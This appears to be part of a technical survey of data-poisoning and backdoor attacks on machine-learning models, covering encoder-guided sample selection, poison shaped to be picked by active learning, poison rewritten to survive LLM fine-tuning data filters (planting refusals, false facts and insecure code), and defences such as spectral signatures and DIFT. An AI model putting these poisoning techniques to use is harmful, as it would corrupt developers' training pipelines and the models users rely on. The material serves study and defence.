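The best evidence that encoders trained without labels choose more effective samples comes from a test on photographs of public figures. When the attacker altered half of one person's pictures, the attack success rate was 29% with random choice, 40% with the supervised encoder and 62% with VICReg. When the attacker altered a fifth, the rates were 13%, 19% and 25%. A plausible reason is that training with labels teaches an encoder to discard details that don't help distinguish ImageNet's categories. That does little harm if the victim's classes are cats and lorries, but the discarded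 details may be what distinguishes one face from another. However, the test used only one person, one trigger and one victim network.

A change of style seems to matter less than a change of subject. On ImageNet-Sketch, a set of drawings, choosing samples with an encoder raised the attack's success rate from 19% to 31% with the blended trigger and from 29% to 39% with the wave trigger. The patch trigger succeeded less than 3% of the time either way. Nguyen and colleagues report only one encoder for this dataset, so these results don't help compare encoder training methods.

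### Seven encoders with the same rule

The main comparison used only one encoder of each type, so it can't separate the effect of labels from the peculiarities of the two networks. A smaller experiment by Nguyen and colleagues helps because it used more encoders. They altered the 500 most unusual pictures in a CIFAR-10 class and trained ResNet-18 on the modified dataset. The table gives the attack success rates in percent.

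| Encoder | Trained with | Patch | Blended | Wave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (random choice) | – | 45.0 | 37.6 | 60.5 |
| CLIP | Captions | 76.0 | 43.2 | 65.5 |
| SimCLRv2 | No labels | 84.6 | 54.3 | 73.6 |
| DINO | No labels | 94.3 | 54.7 | 78.5 |
| VICReg | No labels | 91.7 | 52.9 | 80.6 |
| ConvNeXt | Labels | 86.1 | 54.3 | 72.7 |
| ViT | Labels | 84.0 | 56.0 | 79.7 |
| ResNet-50 | Labels | 92.1 | 60.9 | 85.4 |

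Averaged over the three triggers, the encoders trained without labels reached 73.9% and those trained with labels 74.6%. The differences within each group are much larger. With the wave trigger, ResNet-50 scored almost 13 points higher than ConvNeXt, although both were trained with labels. Without ResNet-50, the supervised average would fall to 72.1%. The supervised encoders' advantage on CIFAR-10 therefore comes mostly from ResNet-50, and the experiments don't show why it does better.

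CLIP, which was trained to match pictures with captions, was the weakest encoder with every trigger, though it still beat random choice. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that training on captions makes an encoder ignore subtle visual details. A caption such as "a plane in the sky" fits thousands of photographs equally well, so training on it does little to separate an oddly angled plane from the others.

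With CLIP, an attacker can also compare each picture with the name of its class and alter the pictures that match the name worst. This did better than using CLIP's nearest-neighbour distances with all three triggers (88%, 51% and 72%), but with the blended and wave triggers it still did worse than all six encoders that learned from pictures without captions. It also requires a class that CLIP can recognise by name, and Nguyen and colleagues note that CLIP has trouble telling apart different people or breeds of dog.

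### When the rule matters more than the encoder

Yang and colleagues found much smaller differences between encoders when they tested DFCS, which picks one typical picture per cluster and relabels it. With the patch trigger and 20 altered CIFAR-10 images, the mean success rates were:

| Encoder | Attack success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 98.3 |
| DINOv2 | 97.0 |
| CLIP | 96.9 |
| ConvNeXt-S | 96.4 |
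| ResNet-50 | 95.5 |

The best and worst encoders differed by only 2.8 points, and selection with even the worst beat RD, the strongest rival selector in that setting, by more than 4 points. Changing the selection rule while keeping the DINOv3 features had a far greater effect. PFS reached only 86%, and k-center about 51%.

The ranking of the encoders also changed. ResNet-50 had the best average of the seven in the search for unusual pictures but came last with DFCS. CLIP went from clearly last to within 1.4 points of first. The differences with DFCS are small enough that the exact order may not mean much, but CLIP's earlier large disadvantage does not appear in them.

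The 100% ceiling is probably part of the explanation, because it leaves good encoders little room to differ. The two rules also depend on features in different ways. If a cluster contains 2,000 ordinary cats, two encoders may place different cats nearest the centre, but either choice will be an ordinary cat. A rule that selects unusual pictures takes them from the far end of a ranking, where switching encoders can replace a truly hard picture with one that the victim model classifies easily. No experiment has tested this directly, and the two sets of results differ in their labels and budgets as well as their rules.

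If this explanation is right, an attacker with false labels can use almost any good public encoder. The supplier has to choose more carefully, but has no data from other classes to test its choice on.

### Encoders with no training at all

Podhajski and colleagues selected queries with an untrained graph encoder in the inductive setting, but trained one in the transductive setting. They based this on results from two earlier methods for training graph encoders, DGI and BGRL. On seven inductive datasets, a classifier built on a trained encoder was only 0.7 to 3.8 points more accurate than one built on an encoder with random weights (94.0% against 93.3% on Reddit, for example). On three transductive citation graphs, the gap was 7 to 13 points, and was largest on Cora (82.3% against 69.3%).

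Random weights can work because much of what a graph encoder does requires no learning. One layer of a graph convolutional network computes

H′ = σ(ÂHW),

where H holds one row of features per node, Â averages each row with those of the node's neighbours, W is a matrix of weights, and σ is a simple nonlinear function. Training changes W but leaves the averaging alone.

Suppose the nodes are research papers, and a feature is 1 if the abstract mentions lasers and 0 otherwise. Two papers don't mention lasers, but one is linked to three papers that do and the other to three that don't. If Â takes a plain average over each paper and its neighbours, the first paper's value becomes 0.75 and the second's stays at 0. Multiplying both by the same nonzero random weight keeps them different. Further layers bring in the neighbours of neighbours. Podhajski and colleagues connect this to the Weisfeiler-Lehman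 test, a procedure for telling graphs apart by repeatedly relabelling each node based on its own label and its neighbours' labels.

If the copy's accuracy comes mostly from averaging over neighbours, removing connections should lower it. When Podhajski and colleagues removed half the connections in the Physics graph, the copy still reached 88.2% accuracy, because the average over the remaining neighbours is usually similar to the average over all of them. When they removed 90%, accuracy fell to 81.5%, not far above the 77.3% it reached with no connections.

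Podhajski and colleagues explain that training helps more in the transductive setting because the encoder can use the whole graph, including the connections of the nodes it will later be tested on. Other differences may also contribute. Transductive graphs are usually small, and the attacks on them used ten queries instead of 100. A classifier with plenty of labels can learn which random features to ignore, but ten answers give it little information for doing so.

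The encoder may also affect which selection rules do worse than random choice. With an untrained encoder, farthest-first selection did much worse than random choice on Physics and CS. With a trained encoder on Cora, it reached 60.5%, compared with about 56% for random queries. The Cora results varied too much to show that farthest-first was better, but it did no obvious harm. Perhaps isolated nodes in a trained feature space more often belong to a class that the attacker has not yet seen. The graphs and budgets also differed, however, so the encoder may not be the cause.

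An untrained encoder that works for graphs may not work for photographs. The connections in a graph give the encoder information about which nodes are related, and a set of separate pictures provides nothing similar.

### Length, angle and squared distance

Even with the same encoder, the attacker can change the ranking by measuring distance differently. Suppose three images have features (1, 0), (3, 0) and (0.8, 0.6). The straight-line distance from the first image is 2 to the second and 0.63 to the third, so the third is its nearest neighbour. Cosine distance ignores length, so it is 0 to the second and 0.2 to the third, which makes the second the nearest. Yang and colleagues scale every feature vector to length one before clustering so that only direction counts. This would help if length mostly reflected a distraction such as contrast, but it would discard a clue to difficulty if length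 reflected how clearly an object was visible.

Squaring the distances can also reverse a ranking. Suppose all vectors have length one, and a picture's score is its average distance to two neighbours. Picture A has neighbours at straight-line distances of 0.1 and 0.9, while both of picture B's are at 0.6. The averages are 0.5 and 0.6, so B is more unusual. Cosine distance is half the squared straight-line distance here, so it gives averages of 0.205 and 0.18. A is now more unusual, because squaring gives its one distant neighbour more weight.

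Isolated pictures affect k-center much more than k-means, because k-center considers only the largest distance while k-means averages squared distances. Raising the distances to higher powers before averaging them would make the largest one increasingly dominate the result, so k-means would behave more like k-center.

### Do neighbours have similar effects?

These distances are useful to an attacker only if samples with similar features also have similar effects on training. In their analysis of DFCS, Yang and colleagues assume that they do.

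Yang and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.81 between coverage and the error in estimated effects, but this only indirectly supports the assumption that neighbouring images have similar effects. The correlation compares averages for whole selectors, in which large errors on individual images can cancel out, so it doesn't show how often the assumption holds for a given pair. A direct test would estimate the effects of individual images and check whether they are more similar within close pairs than within random pairs. The measurements also used only DINOv3 features, so they don't show whether a stronger encoder makes the assumption more accurate.

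Features can carry information about effects, since a linear regression on the victim's own features ranked poison sets well in experiments by Muhamed and colleagues. But that regression was fitted to results from real training runs, so it could give more weight to the directions in feature space that mattered. Cosine distance and k-means weight every direction equally, whether or not it is relevant to the attack.

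### Well-separated classes are harder to damage

Like attackers, many victims use an encoder. They freeze a public one and train only a linear classifier (a *linear head*) on its features. The encoder then determines how far apart the classes are and how widely each one spreads, and both affect how much damage poisoning can do.

In *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023) studied why linear classifiers on some datasets resist the strongest known attacks on overall accuracy, even without a defence. They worked out what the best possible attack can achieve when the classes follow normal distributions. They proved that a linear classifier can resist poisoning if the classes are far apart, each has low variance, and the attacker can choose poisoned points only from a small region. They say these conditions largely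 explain why the same attacks do so much better on some benchmark datasets than on others.

Separation and spread matter because they affect how many inputs lie near the boundary. Suppose one feature separates two equally common classes, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the boundary lies halfway between their centres. If the centres are 6 apart, the classifier gets 0.1% of inputs wrong, and poison that moves the boundary by 1 raises this to 1.1%. If the centres are only 2 apart, the same shift raises the error from 16% to 26%. If they are 6 apart but the standard deviation is 2, it raises the error from 6.7% to 9.1%. The third condition limits how far the boundary can move, since a poisoned point far from all the others can pull it much further than a point among them.

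The proof covers points that an attacker designs, not existing samples that an attacker selects, and it doesn't involve encoders. But it applies to a linear head if the encoder's features roughly satisfy the proof's assumptions. Choosing an encoder that separates the classes well may therefore give a victim some resistance as well as accuracy.

### Poisoning a head on a frozen encoder

*Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Feature Extractors* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) studies an attacker who adds poisoned samples to lower overall accuracy. The attacker knows the training data, the encoder's weights and the training procedure.

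Their main method, Gradient Canceling, first alters the weights of a good head until it performs badly. It then designs poisoned samples that make the victim's training end at those bad weights. Training settles where the total gradient is zero, so the poison has to cancel the gradient of the clean data:

∇ℓ(clean data; ŵ) + ∇ℓ(poison; ŵ) = 0,

where ŵ is the bad head and each term is a sum over samples. If there are 3 poisoned samples for every 100 clean ones, the average poisoned gradient has to be about 33 times as large as the average clean gradient and point the other way.

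For a linear head with the usual classification loss, the length of one sample's gradient is the length of its error vector times the length of its feature vector. The error vector is the difference between the predicted and ideal probabilities, and its length can't exceed √2, so a very large gradient requires a very long feature vector. This fits the results of Lu and colleagues, whose unrestricted attack produced images with no recognisable content and much larger pixel values than real images. A simple filter could remove them. The gradient formula also suggests that a victim could limit the influence of any one sample by scaling all feature vectors to length one before training the head.

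In Lu and colleagues' comparison, poisoning reduced accuracy more when the victim trained its head on a dataset the encoder hadn't learned from. With a 3% budget and no restriction on how the poisoned images looked, accuracy dropped by 39.4% on the new dataset and by 29.5% on the one the encoder had learned from. When the poisoned images had to resemble real ones, the drops were only 4.4% and 2.5%. The encoder's features probably separate the classes of an unfamiliar dataset less well, which would make the victim more vulnerable under Suya and colleagues' theory, but the comparison doesn't isolate that cause.

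Lu and colleagues split the search for ordinary-looking poison into stages. They chose the bad head, worked out which poisoned feature vectors would lead training to it, and then looked for realistic images with roughly those features. This was more effective than the restricted version of the original attack. The encoder therefore limits the attacker as well as helping it, because the attacker can use a harmful feature vector only if it can find an acceptable image that produces it.

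### Using features to choose whom to harm

In a *subpopulation attack*, the attacker wants the model to fail on one kind of input and work normally on everything else. *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jagielski, Severi and colleagues, 2020) introduced it as a threat to large, varied datasets. The attacker needs no trigger, because the model misclassifies ordinary inputs from the chosen group. If the group makes up 1% of the data, even complete failure on it lowers overall accuracy by at most one percentage point, so the owner may not notice.

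An attacker can use features to choose which group of data to target. *Fragile Giants* (2024) describes one way to find such groups by clustering the data by a model's internal representations. In its version of the attack, the attacker then changes the labels of training samples to raise the error rate on the chosen group. The encoder therefore directly affects which group is harmed. For example, it might group birds photographed over water if it responds to background, or long-legged birds if it responds to shape.

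Groups also differ in how easy they are to attack. *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* (2023) tested many groups in Adult, a standard set of census records, and found wide differences even with the strongest available attacks. An attacker that doesn't care exactly whom it harms can gain by picking a vulnerable group. Suya and colleagues' conditions suggest that groups close to the boundary between classes are more vulnerable, but their theorem concerns overall accuracy rather than single groups.

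Jagielski and colleagues prove that under some assumptions no defence against subpopulation attacks is possible. One difficulty is that if the defender knows about a small group only from the training data, and the attacker controls most of that data, false labels can look like a real peculiarity of the group. A defender can use the same kind of clustering to measure each group's accuracy separately, but this requires test data with trusted labels.

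### Who gains from better features?

Better features can help both sides, but not equally in every attack. The DFCS results suggest that strengthening the attacker's encoder adds little once the selection rule is good. A stronger victim network may make more difference.

Nguyen and colleagues also trained a vision transformer on CIFAR-10 with 500 altered images. It reached 98.8% accuracy on clean images, compared with about 95% for ResNet-18. When the altered images were chosen at random, the patch trigger worked on 11% of test images for the transformer and 45% for ResNet-18. When they were chosen by VICReg or a similar encoder, the rates were 47% and 92%. The transformer was also less vulnerable to the blended and wave triggers. We would expect this from the shortcut explanation, since learning a trigger helps a model less if it already recognises nearly every aeroplane. But the two networks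 also differ in design, so better features may not be the only cause. Choosing images with an encoder still quadrupled the patch's success rate against the transformer.

Freezing the encoder protects the victim in another way. The head receives only the features, so if the trigger leaves an image's features unchanged, the head's output doesn't change either. More generally, the trigger can change a linear head's score for a class by at most the length of that class's weight vector times the distance the features move. A backdoor is therefore difficult to create when the encoder barely responds to the trigger, however well the attacker chooses samples.

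This reverses the advice behind PFS, which picks images whose features barely change when the trigger is added. That rule makes sense when the victim trains the whole network, which can then learn to detect the trigger. If the victim freezes the same encoder, the head can learn the least about the trigger from those images. An attacker therefore needs to know both which encoder to use and whether the victim will train its own features.

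Lu and colleagues found a similar benefit for the victim with *unlearnable examples*, an attack that adds slight noise to every training image so that a network learns the noise instead of the content. A popular version of the attack was much less effective when the victim trained only a head on a frozen encoder, even though the attacker could alter the entire training set. The victim must still trust whoever trained the encoder, and Lu and colleagues assume that the encoder is clean.

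## Can a pipeline's own data selection be turned against it?

Many victims score the samples they collect and keep or label only the highest-scoring ones for training. A poisoned sample does no harm if the victim leaves it out. But an attacker who knows the scoring rule can make poisoned samples that score well, and the victim will then use part of its labeling or training budget on them.

In active learning, an acquisition function chooses the training samples. The customer used this method earlier to copy a model, but here the model's owner uses it, and people label the samples the function picks in each round.

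### Three measures of uncertainty

The most common acquisition functions pick the samples the current model is least certain about. Two of them, entropy and margin, appeared in the section on copying. A third, *least confidence*, picks the samples whose highest class probability is lowest.

Suppose the model gives one image probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for three classes, and gives a second image 0.52, 0.47 and 0.01. The first image's entropy is −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2) = 0.35 + 0.36 + 0.32 = 1.03. The second's is 0.74, so entropy sampling selects the first image. Least-confidence sampling also selects the first, because its highest probability is 0.5, compared with 0.52 for the second. Margin sampling selects the second, because its top two probabilities differ by only 0.05, compared with 0.2 for the first.

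### Shaping poison to be selected

Zhi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Selection-Based Vulnerabilities*, attack an owner who uses active learning to adapt a working model to new kinds of data. Their attacker can see the current model's weights and alter some of the new samples before they enter the pool, but it can't influence the labels. The attack, called ALA, starts with images of the target class that already have high entropy. Adding a trigger can make the model more certain about an image, so ALA then looks for a version x′ of each image that maximises

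H(M(τ(x′))),

where τ adds the trigger, M gives the model's class probabilities and H is their entropy. It makes small changes to the image, such as blurring it or adjusting the brightness, keeps the version with the highest entropy and repeats this for up to 15 rounds.

Zhi and colleagues tested ALA on CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) and SVHN (house numbers). They distorted the test images until the model misclassified them, then used the distorted images as the pool. The owner labelled 1% of the pool in each of ten rounds. The table gives the CIFAR-10 results, in percent, when 0.5% of the pool carried a wave trigger.

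| Acquisition function | Poison selected, unshaped | Poison selected, shaped | Attack success, unshaped | Attack success, shaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 7.6 | 8.6 | 14.6 | 16.4 |
| Entropy | 29.1 | 89.4 | 29.7 | 43.7 |
| Margin | 14.6 | 35.5 | 21.0 | 30.0 |
| Least confidence | 28.5 | 95.8 | 27.1 | 48.2 |

Shaping tripled the share of poison that entropy selected. Margin was harder to exploit, probably because ALA maximises entropy and the two measures can rank images differently, as in the example above. An attacker who expected the owner to use margin could maximise uncertainty by that measure instead.

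### Where the 94% comes from

Zhi and colleagues report attack success rates of up to 94% with 0.5 to 1.0% of the pool poisoned. The next table shows how much the success rate, in percent, varies with the dataset and trigger for shaped poison at 1.0%. The second trigger type combines a small patch with noise that disturbs the image's own features. For the last column, the experimenters put all the poison into the first labelled batch.

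| Dataset | Trigger | Random | Entropy | Margin | Least confidence | All poison included |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Wave | 19.9 | 48.1 | 38.1 | 52.2 | 60.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Wave | 21.6 | 34.2 | 27.0 | 34.8 | 31.5 |
| SVHN | Wave | 84.4 | 94.0 | 90.6 | 94.1 | 94.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | Patch and noise | 11.5 | 33.8 | 20.5 | 34.9 | 66.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Patch and noise | 13.3 | 22.4 | 15.0 | 23.8 | 47.6 |
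| SVHN | Patch and noise | 10.1 | 10.1 | 10.1 | 10.2 | 10.1 |

The 94% comes from the wave trigger on house numbers, where random selection already reached 84%, so ALA added only about 10 points there, compared with around 30 on CIFAR-10. The other trigger never worked on house numbers, even when all the poison was included.

In the patch-and-noise results on CIFAR-10, least confidence selected 78% of the poison, yet the attack reached only about half the success rate of the run that included everything. This suggests that shaping an image to raise its entropy may also make it weaker poison, although Zhi and colleagues didn't test that effect.

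Some of the figures may be unreliable. With 0.5% poison on SVHN, the selection rates for the two triggers are identical in every cell, which looks like a copying error. The success rate under random selection also ranged from 51% to 74% across four versions of the wave attack, though shaping should hardly affect that rate.

ALA's main limitation is that it needs the victim's current model. When the attacker shaped the poison on a model with a different architecture or different starting weights, both the selection rate and the success rate fell to about the level of random selection. Two equally accurate models can be uncertain about different images.

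### Why correct labels get past annotators

People look at every image the acquisition function selects, but ALA is a clean-label attack, so it relies on them to label the altered images correctly. Checking the labels again would therefore only confirm that they are correct.

Annotators could notice the alteration itself if the owner asked them to report anything odd. Zhi and colleagues call the triggers imperceptible, but they did not test this on human annotators, since they took the labels from the datasets. Their wave changes pixel values by up to about a fifth of the full range, assuming the usual scale, so people might well see it. But the pool's other images were also distorted, which would make the wave less noticeable.

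Some earlier attacks on active learning worked only if the annotators made mistakes. *Adversarial Learning* (2017) showed that an attacker could lower a classifier's accuracy even when the annotators made none.

### An attack through a shared encoder

*Adversarial Vulnerability of Active Transfer Learning* (2021) described a poisoning attack that uses the acquisition function before Zhi and colleagues called ALA the first framework to do so. In the 2021 attack, the victim trains a small head on a frozen encoder. The attacker slightly changes images from different classes so that the encoder gives them all nearly the same feature vector.

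The annotators label these images correctly, but the head receives the same input with contradictory labels. If ten classes appear equally often at that point, the head's best prediction gives each one a probability of 10%. The entropy is then ln 10, or about 2.30, the maximum for ten classes. More labels don't resolve the contradiction, so the system keeps selecting these images for labeling and selects almost nothing else.

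The altered images collide in the encoder's feature space, which doesn't change when the head is retrained. An attacker who knows which public encoder the victim uses may therefore need less information about the victim than ALA requires. Unlike ALA, this attack aims to damage the model generally rather than plant a backdoor.

### Coresets can leave poison out

A *coreset* is a small part of a dataset chosen so that a model trained on it performs about as well as one trained on the whole dataset. *Data pruning* is the same idea, framed as discarding the other samples. Many methods keep the samples that are hard or uncertain for a model. These methods tend to discard the poison used in ordinary backdoors, even though active learning, which also favors such samples, keeps poison.

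Zhao and Wressnegger (2026), in *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy*, poisoned 5% of CIFAR-10 with a blended trigger and selected coresets using several standard scores. Coresets chosen by entropy, margin or least confidence contained less than 5% poison. A model learns a trigger quickly and becomes confident about the samples that carry it, so those samples score as uninformative.

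The difference from active learning is probably timing. An acquisition function scores samples before the model has trained on the trigger, while these coreset methods score them afterwards.

The protection is unreliable, though. The amount of poison varied widely between runs, and even a small share can be enough to plant a backdoor. A coreset of 20,000 images with 0.5% poison contains 100 poisoned images, and Yang and colleagues planted a backdoor with 20, although they used a different trigger. EL2N kept the attack success rate at 2 to 6% with the blended trigger but failed against a trigger that warps the image. Zhao and Wressnegger got more stable results by averaging entropy over many epochs and built a defence on this method.

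Zhao and Wressnegger reject k-center as a defence, arguing that a coreset that covers the whole dataset is more likely to include the poison.

Attackers who choose their samples could make the problem worse. FUS keeps the poisoned samples that a surrogate model forgets most often, and forgetting events are also a standard score for selecting coresets. Nguyen and colleagues' supplier poisons the most unusual images in its class, an idea from data-pruning research. Suppose the supplier poisons the 250 most unusual of its 5,000 images, and the victim then discards the most typical quarter of the class. If the trigger doesn't change the ranking much, all 250 remain and their share of the class rises from 5% to 6.7%.

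### Selecting fine-tuning data by quality

Language model developers often fine-tune on only the highest-scoring part of a large dataset. In *High-quality Data Do not Mean Safe! Poisoning LLMs after Data Selection*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) mixed 100 poisoned examples with 1,900 ordinary ones, then removed the examples that a quality scorer rated lowest. Only 30% of openly harmful examples survived when the filter removed 10% of the data, and none survived when it removed 90%.

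The researchers then rewrote harmful examples to score well on quality while keeping their effect on the model. At least 91% of these survived the strictest filter. That filter keeps only 200 examples, so the poisoned share of the data rose from 5% to nearly half. On a harm scale from 1 to 5, Llama 2 scored 3.30 after training on what remained, compared with 1.65 when the original data contained no poison. Rewritten examples that had started out harmless also survived well, but they did much less damage, and on one model they did none.

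Ren, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Defending Utility-Hijacking in Instruction-Tuning Data Selection*, found that survival depends on both the selector and the type of harm. Their attacker is a data supplier that writes several versions of each poisoned example, scores them with a copy of the selector and submits the best. They measure *enrichment*, which is the share of poison in the selected data divided by its share in the pool. If S_p is the fraction of poison that gets selected, S_c the fraction of clean data and r the poison's share of the pool, then

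E = S_p / (r S_p + (1 − r) S_c).

If poison makes up 10% of the pool and the selector keeps 60% of the poison but only 10% of the clean data, then E = 0.6 / (0.06 + 0.09) = 4, so poison makes up 40% of the selected data.

Each selector in the table kept 15% of the pool. IFD scores difficulty, while DEITA and AlpaGasus score quality. The share of poison a selector kept equals its enrichment times 0.15.

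| Planted behaviour | Selector | Enrichment | Poison kept | Effect on the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmless requests | IFD | 6.07 | 91% | Refusals rose from 0% to 94% |
| Refusing harmless requests | DEITA | 0.93 | 14% | Refusals rose from 0% to 1% |
| False facts | DEITA | 3.64 | 55% | Truthfulness fell by 7 points |
| False facts | AlpaGasus | 0.20 | 3% | Almost none |
| Insecure code | DEITA | 6.67 | 100% | Insecure answers rose from 0% to 57% |
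| Insecure code | IFD | 0 | 0% | Not tested |

Choosing among several versions matters a great deal, since IFD's enrichment for the refusal examples was only 1.21 without it. But no selector was safe in general, since DEITA rejected most of the refusal poison but accepted all of the insecure code. The evidence of harm is weakest for false facts, because the selector showed no extra effect over random selection on a larger model.

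### Adding random choices

The simplest remedy is to select some or all of the data at random. Ren and colleagues tested fully random selection against refusal examples designed to be picked by another selector, LESS. Enrichment fell from about 5 to 1.11, and the model's refusal rate fell from 19% to 1%. With fully random selection, however, the pipeline's owner loses any benefit the selector provided.

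Owners can also mix the two. *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification* (2019) describes a system that, for each label, picks at random from criteria such as the most uncertain sample, the most unusual one or a random one. In its tests, this kind of mixture defeated an attack on overall accuracy without significantly reducing accuracy or needing many extra queries. Zhi and colleagues suggest randomising the acquisition function to defend against ALA but don't test it.

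A little randomness in the selection probably wouldn't be enough. Suppose the pool has 10,000 images, 50 of them poisoned, and the owner labels 100 per round for ten rounds. Even if nine in ten choices are random, the owner still chooses 100 images by score, enough to include all the poison if it stays at the top of the ranking. It may not stay there, because ALA shapes images for one version of the model. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, entropy-based selection picked almost no more shaped poison after the first round. Making only ten scored choices per round could therefore help considerably, because only about ten poisoned images would get in before the first retraining.

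### Requiring two selectors to agree

Combining entropy, margin and least confidence would offer little protection against an attacker who prepared for it. An image is most uncertain by all three measures when the model gives every class the same probability, so an attacker can satisfy all three by aiming for that output.

Ren and colleagues instead pair the existing selector with the one whose rankings agree with it least, and judge each example by the worse of its two ranks. An example in the top 2% for one selector and the top 60% for the other is treated as top 60%. It therefore ranks below an example in the top 10% for one and the top 20% for the other, which is treated as top 20%.

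This reduced enrichment from 3.59 to 0.67 for false facts and from 6.67 to 0 for insecure code, and the model stopped giving insecure answers in the test. This also kept 96% and 90% of the valuable clean examples that the original selector had found, while switching entirely to the second selector would have kept only 51% and 60%.

The method also worked when the attacker knew both selectors and chose the versions that did best under the combined rule. Enrichment stayed at 0 for insecure code and rose from 0.44 to 0.56 for false facts. But the attacker could only choose among texts it had already generated. Rewriting texts to satisfy both selectors, as Li and colleagues do for quality and harm, would be a harder test.

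Developers have to choose the partner by measurement. The poison that Li and colleagues shaped for one quality scorer also survived two others unusually well, so a second quality scorer may add little protection. Yet AlpaGasus, the partner that worked for false facts, is a quality scorer like DEITA. Ren and colleagues also found that arbitrary pairs don't reliably protect the model.

### Watching or limiting each source

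A pipeline owner who knows where each example came from can check whether the selector picks one supplier's examples suspiciously often. If a supplier provides 100 of 1,000 examples and the selector keeps 150, about 15 of those should be the supplier's. Thirty or more would almost never happen by chance. Ren and colleagues use an exact version of this test, but only to flag suppliers for review, because an honest supplier with unusually good data would also stand out.

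The test works well when the poisoned data comes from a single source, but not when the attacker spreads it across several. With six suppliers, it detected the attack 48% of the time for false facts and 34% for insecure code, and less often under a stricter correction for false alarms.

Ren and colleagues test only the audit. A stronger measure would be a fixed cap that limits each supplier's share of the selected data to its share of the pool. Splitting into six accounts wouldn't help the attacker, because the six caps would add up to the original one. But the attacker could still gain by padding its contribution with harmless examples. If a supplier provides 10% of the pool, with one poisoned example for every nine harmless ones, and the poisoned examples score highest, they could fill its whole allowance. Poison would then rise from 1% of the pool to as much as 10% of the training data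 without breaking the cap.

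## Which defences hold against well-chosen samples?

A defence that works against randomly chosen poison samples may do little against carefully chosen ones. Nguyen and colleagues poisoned CIFAR-10 with correctly labelled images, then treated the trained models with CLP, which removes the parts of a network that react most strongly to small changes in their input. The patch trigger then worked only 13% of the time if the attacker had chosen the images at random, but 86% of the time if an encoder had chosen them, which is close to its rate without any defence. A developer who tested CLP only on random poison would have thought it effective.

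Defences differ in how much the defender must know about the poison. Some search the training data for a particular trace of it, and some of these also need an estimate of how many samples the attacker altered. Others limit the effect of unusual samples without identifying the poison. The strictest kind assumes only a maximum number of altered samples.

### Looking for a second cluster

Activation clustering, which Chen, Carvalho and colleagues proposed in 2018, uses the victim's own network as the encoder. An ordinary aeroplane and a relabelled cat with a trigger both get the label "aeroplane", but for different reasons, so their features should differ. The defender looks for this difference as follows:

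1. Train a model on the suspect data.
2. For each label, collect the last-layer features of every image with that label and compress them to a few dimensions.
3. Split them into two clusters with k-means.
4. Treat one cluster as suspect if it is much smaller than the other, or if a model trained without it gives its images a different label.
5. Remove or relabel the suspect images and train again.

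Spectral signatures, by Tran, Li and Madry in 2018, starts with the same features but gives each image a score:

1. For each label, subtract the average feature vector from every image's features.
2. Find the direction in which the results vary most.
3. Score each image by its squared distance from the average along that direction.
4. Remove the highest scorers, one and a half times as many as the largest number of poisoned images expected, and train again.

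Both methods work best when the poison accounts for much of the variation within a class. DFCS, the selector that picks one typical image per cluster, relabels 20 CIFAR-10 images, so 0.4% of the target class's 5,020 images are poisoned.

Suppose the clean images vary most in their backgrounds, with a standard deviation of 1 along that direction. Along the direction that separates them from the poison, both groups have a standard deviation of only 0.3. If the centres of the two groups are Δ apart and p is the poisoned share, the total variance along the separating direction is

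0.09 + p(1 − p)Δ².

Spectral signatures pick this direction over the backgrounds only if the total exceeds 1. With 20 poisoned images, that requires a Δ of more than 15, whereas 3.3 would be enough if the attacker had relabelled 500.

k-means has a similar problem. Splitting off m poisoned images from a class of n lowers the total squared distance to the cluster centres by

m(n − m)Δ² / n,

which is about 20Δ² here. If the backgrounds follow a normal distribution, splitting the class down the middle by background lowers the total by about 3,200. k-means therefore separates the poison only if Δ is more than about 13, compared with a little under 3 for 500 poisoned images.

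Gaps that large are possible, because a network that has learned the trigger well may place all triggered images far from everything else, but the defender can't count on them.

Nguyen and colleagues tested both methods on their clean-label attack, in which the poisoned images belong to the target class. Activation clustering found none of the poison with any of three triggers. It also found none when the attacker chose the images at random, so careful selection isn't the reason it failed.

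Spectral signatures and its refinement, SPECTRE, caught between 38% and 58% of the poison chosen with an encoder, but also discarded half of the clean images. Discarding half of the images at random would have done about as well. The published rates imply that the detectors discarded about 25,000 of the 50,000 images in every test, which suggests that the number was a fixed setting. A higher threshold would have kept more clean images but caught less poison.

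Selection had no consistent effect on detection. Choosing images by encoder lowered the share that spectral signatures detected from 76% to 53% with the blended trigger, but raised it from 33% to 58% with the patch.

### Poison that blends in

*Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2023) shows how an attacker can also prevent poisoned images from forming a separate cluster. The attacker leaves the correct label on some of the images that carry the trigger, so the model has to use the rest of the image as well as the trigger. The attacker also uses a weaker or partial trigger during training and the full one later. The features of the poisoned images then mix with those of clean ones, and detectors that depend on a gap between them can fail.

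These changes affect how the poisoned samples are built, so an attacker could apply them to images chosen by DFCS. But the correctly labelled decoys would use up part of the budget, which might weaken the backdoor. Similarly, the boundary images chosen by confidence-driven sampling are less conspicuous after relabelling but plant a weaker backdoor.

### Unusually dense groups

Zhu, Jin and colleagues, in *DIFT* (2026), protect the training of the encoder itself. They consider *contrastive learning*, which trains an encoder without labels by pulling altered versions of the same image together in feature space and, in many methods, pushing different images apart. Their attacker adds a trigger to images of one class and publishes them, hoping that somebody will collect them for training. The poisoned images tend to end up packed closely together, so DIFT looks for abnormally dense groups while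 training is still under way:

1. After each epoch, measure the distance from every image to its k-th nearest neighbour, and keep the images for which it is smallest.
2. Compare these candidates with ten trusted images from each class. An honest image should lie near the trusted images of some class, so drop the candidates that do.
3. Repeat after later epochs, keeping only images that are flagged every time, until the list stops changing.
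4. Add other images that closely resemble those on the list.
5. Train the encoder briefly to push the listed images apart, then continue training on the rest of the data.

DIFT would need only 100 trusted images for CIFAR-10. Zhu and colleagues say that earlier defences commonly assumed that 5% of the data was trusted, which would be 2,500 images. They report that DIFT greatly reduces the success of backdoor attacks without reducing accuracy on clean data.

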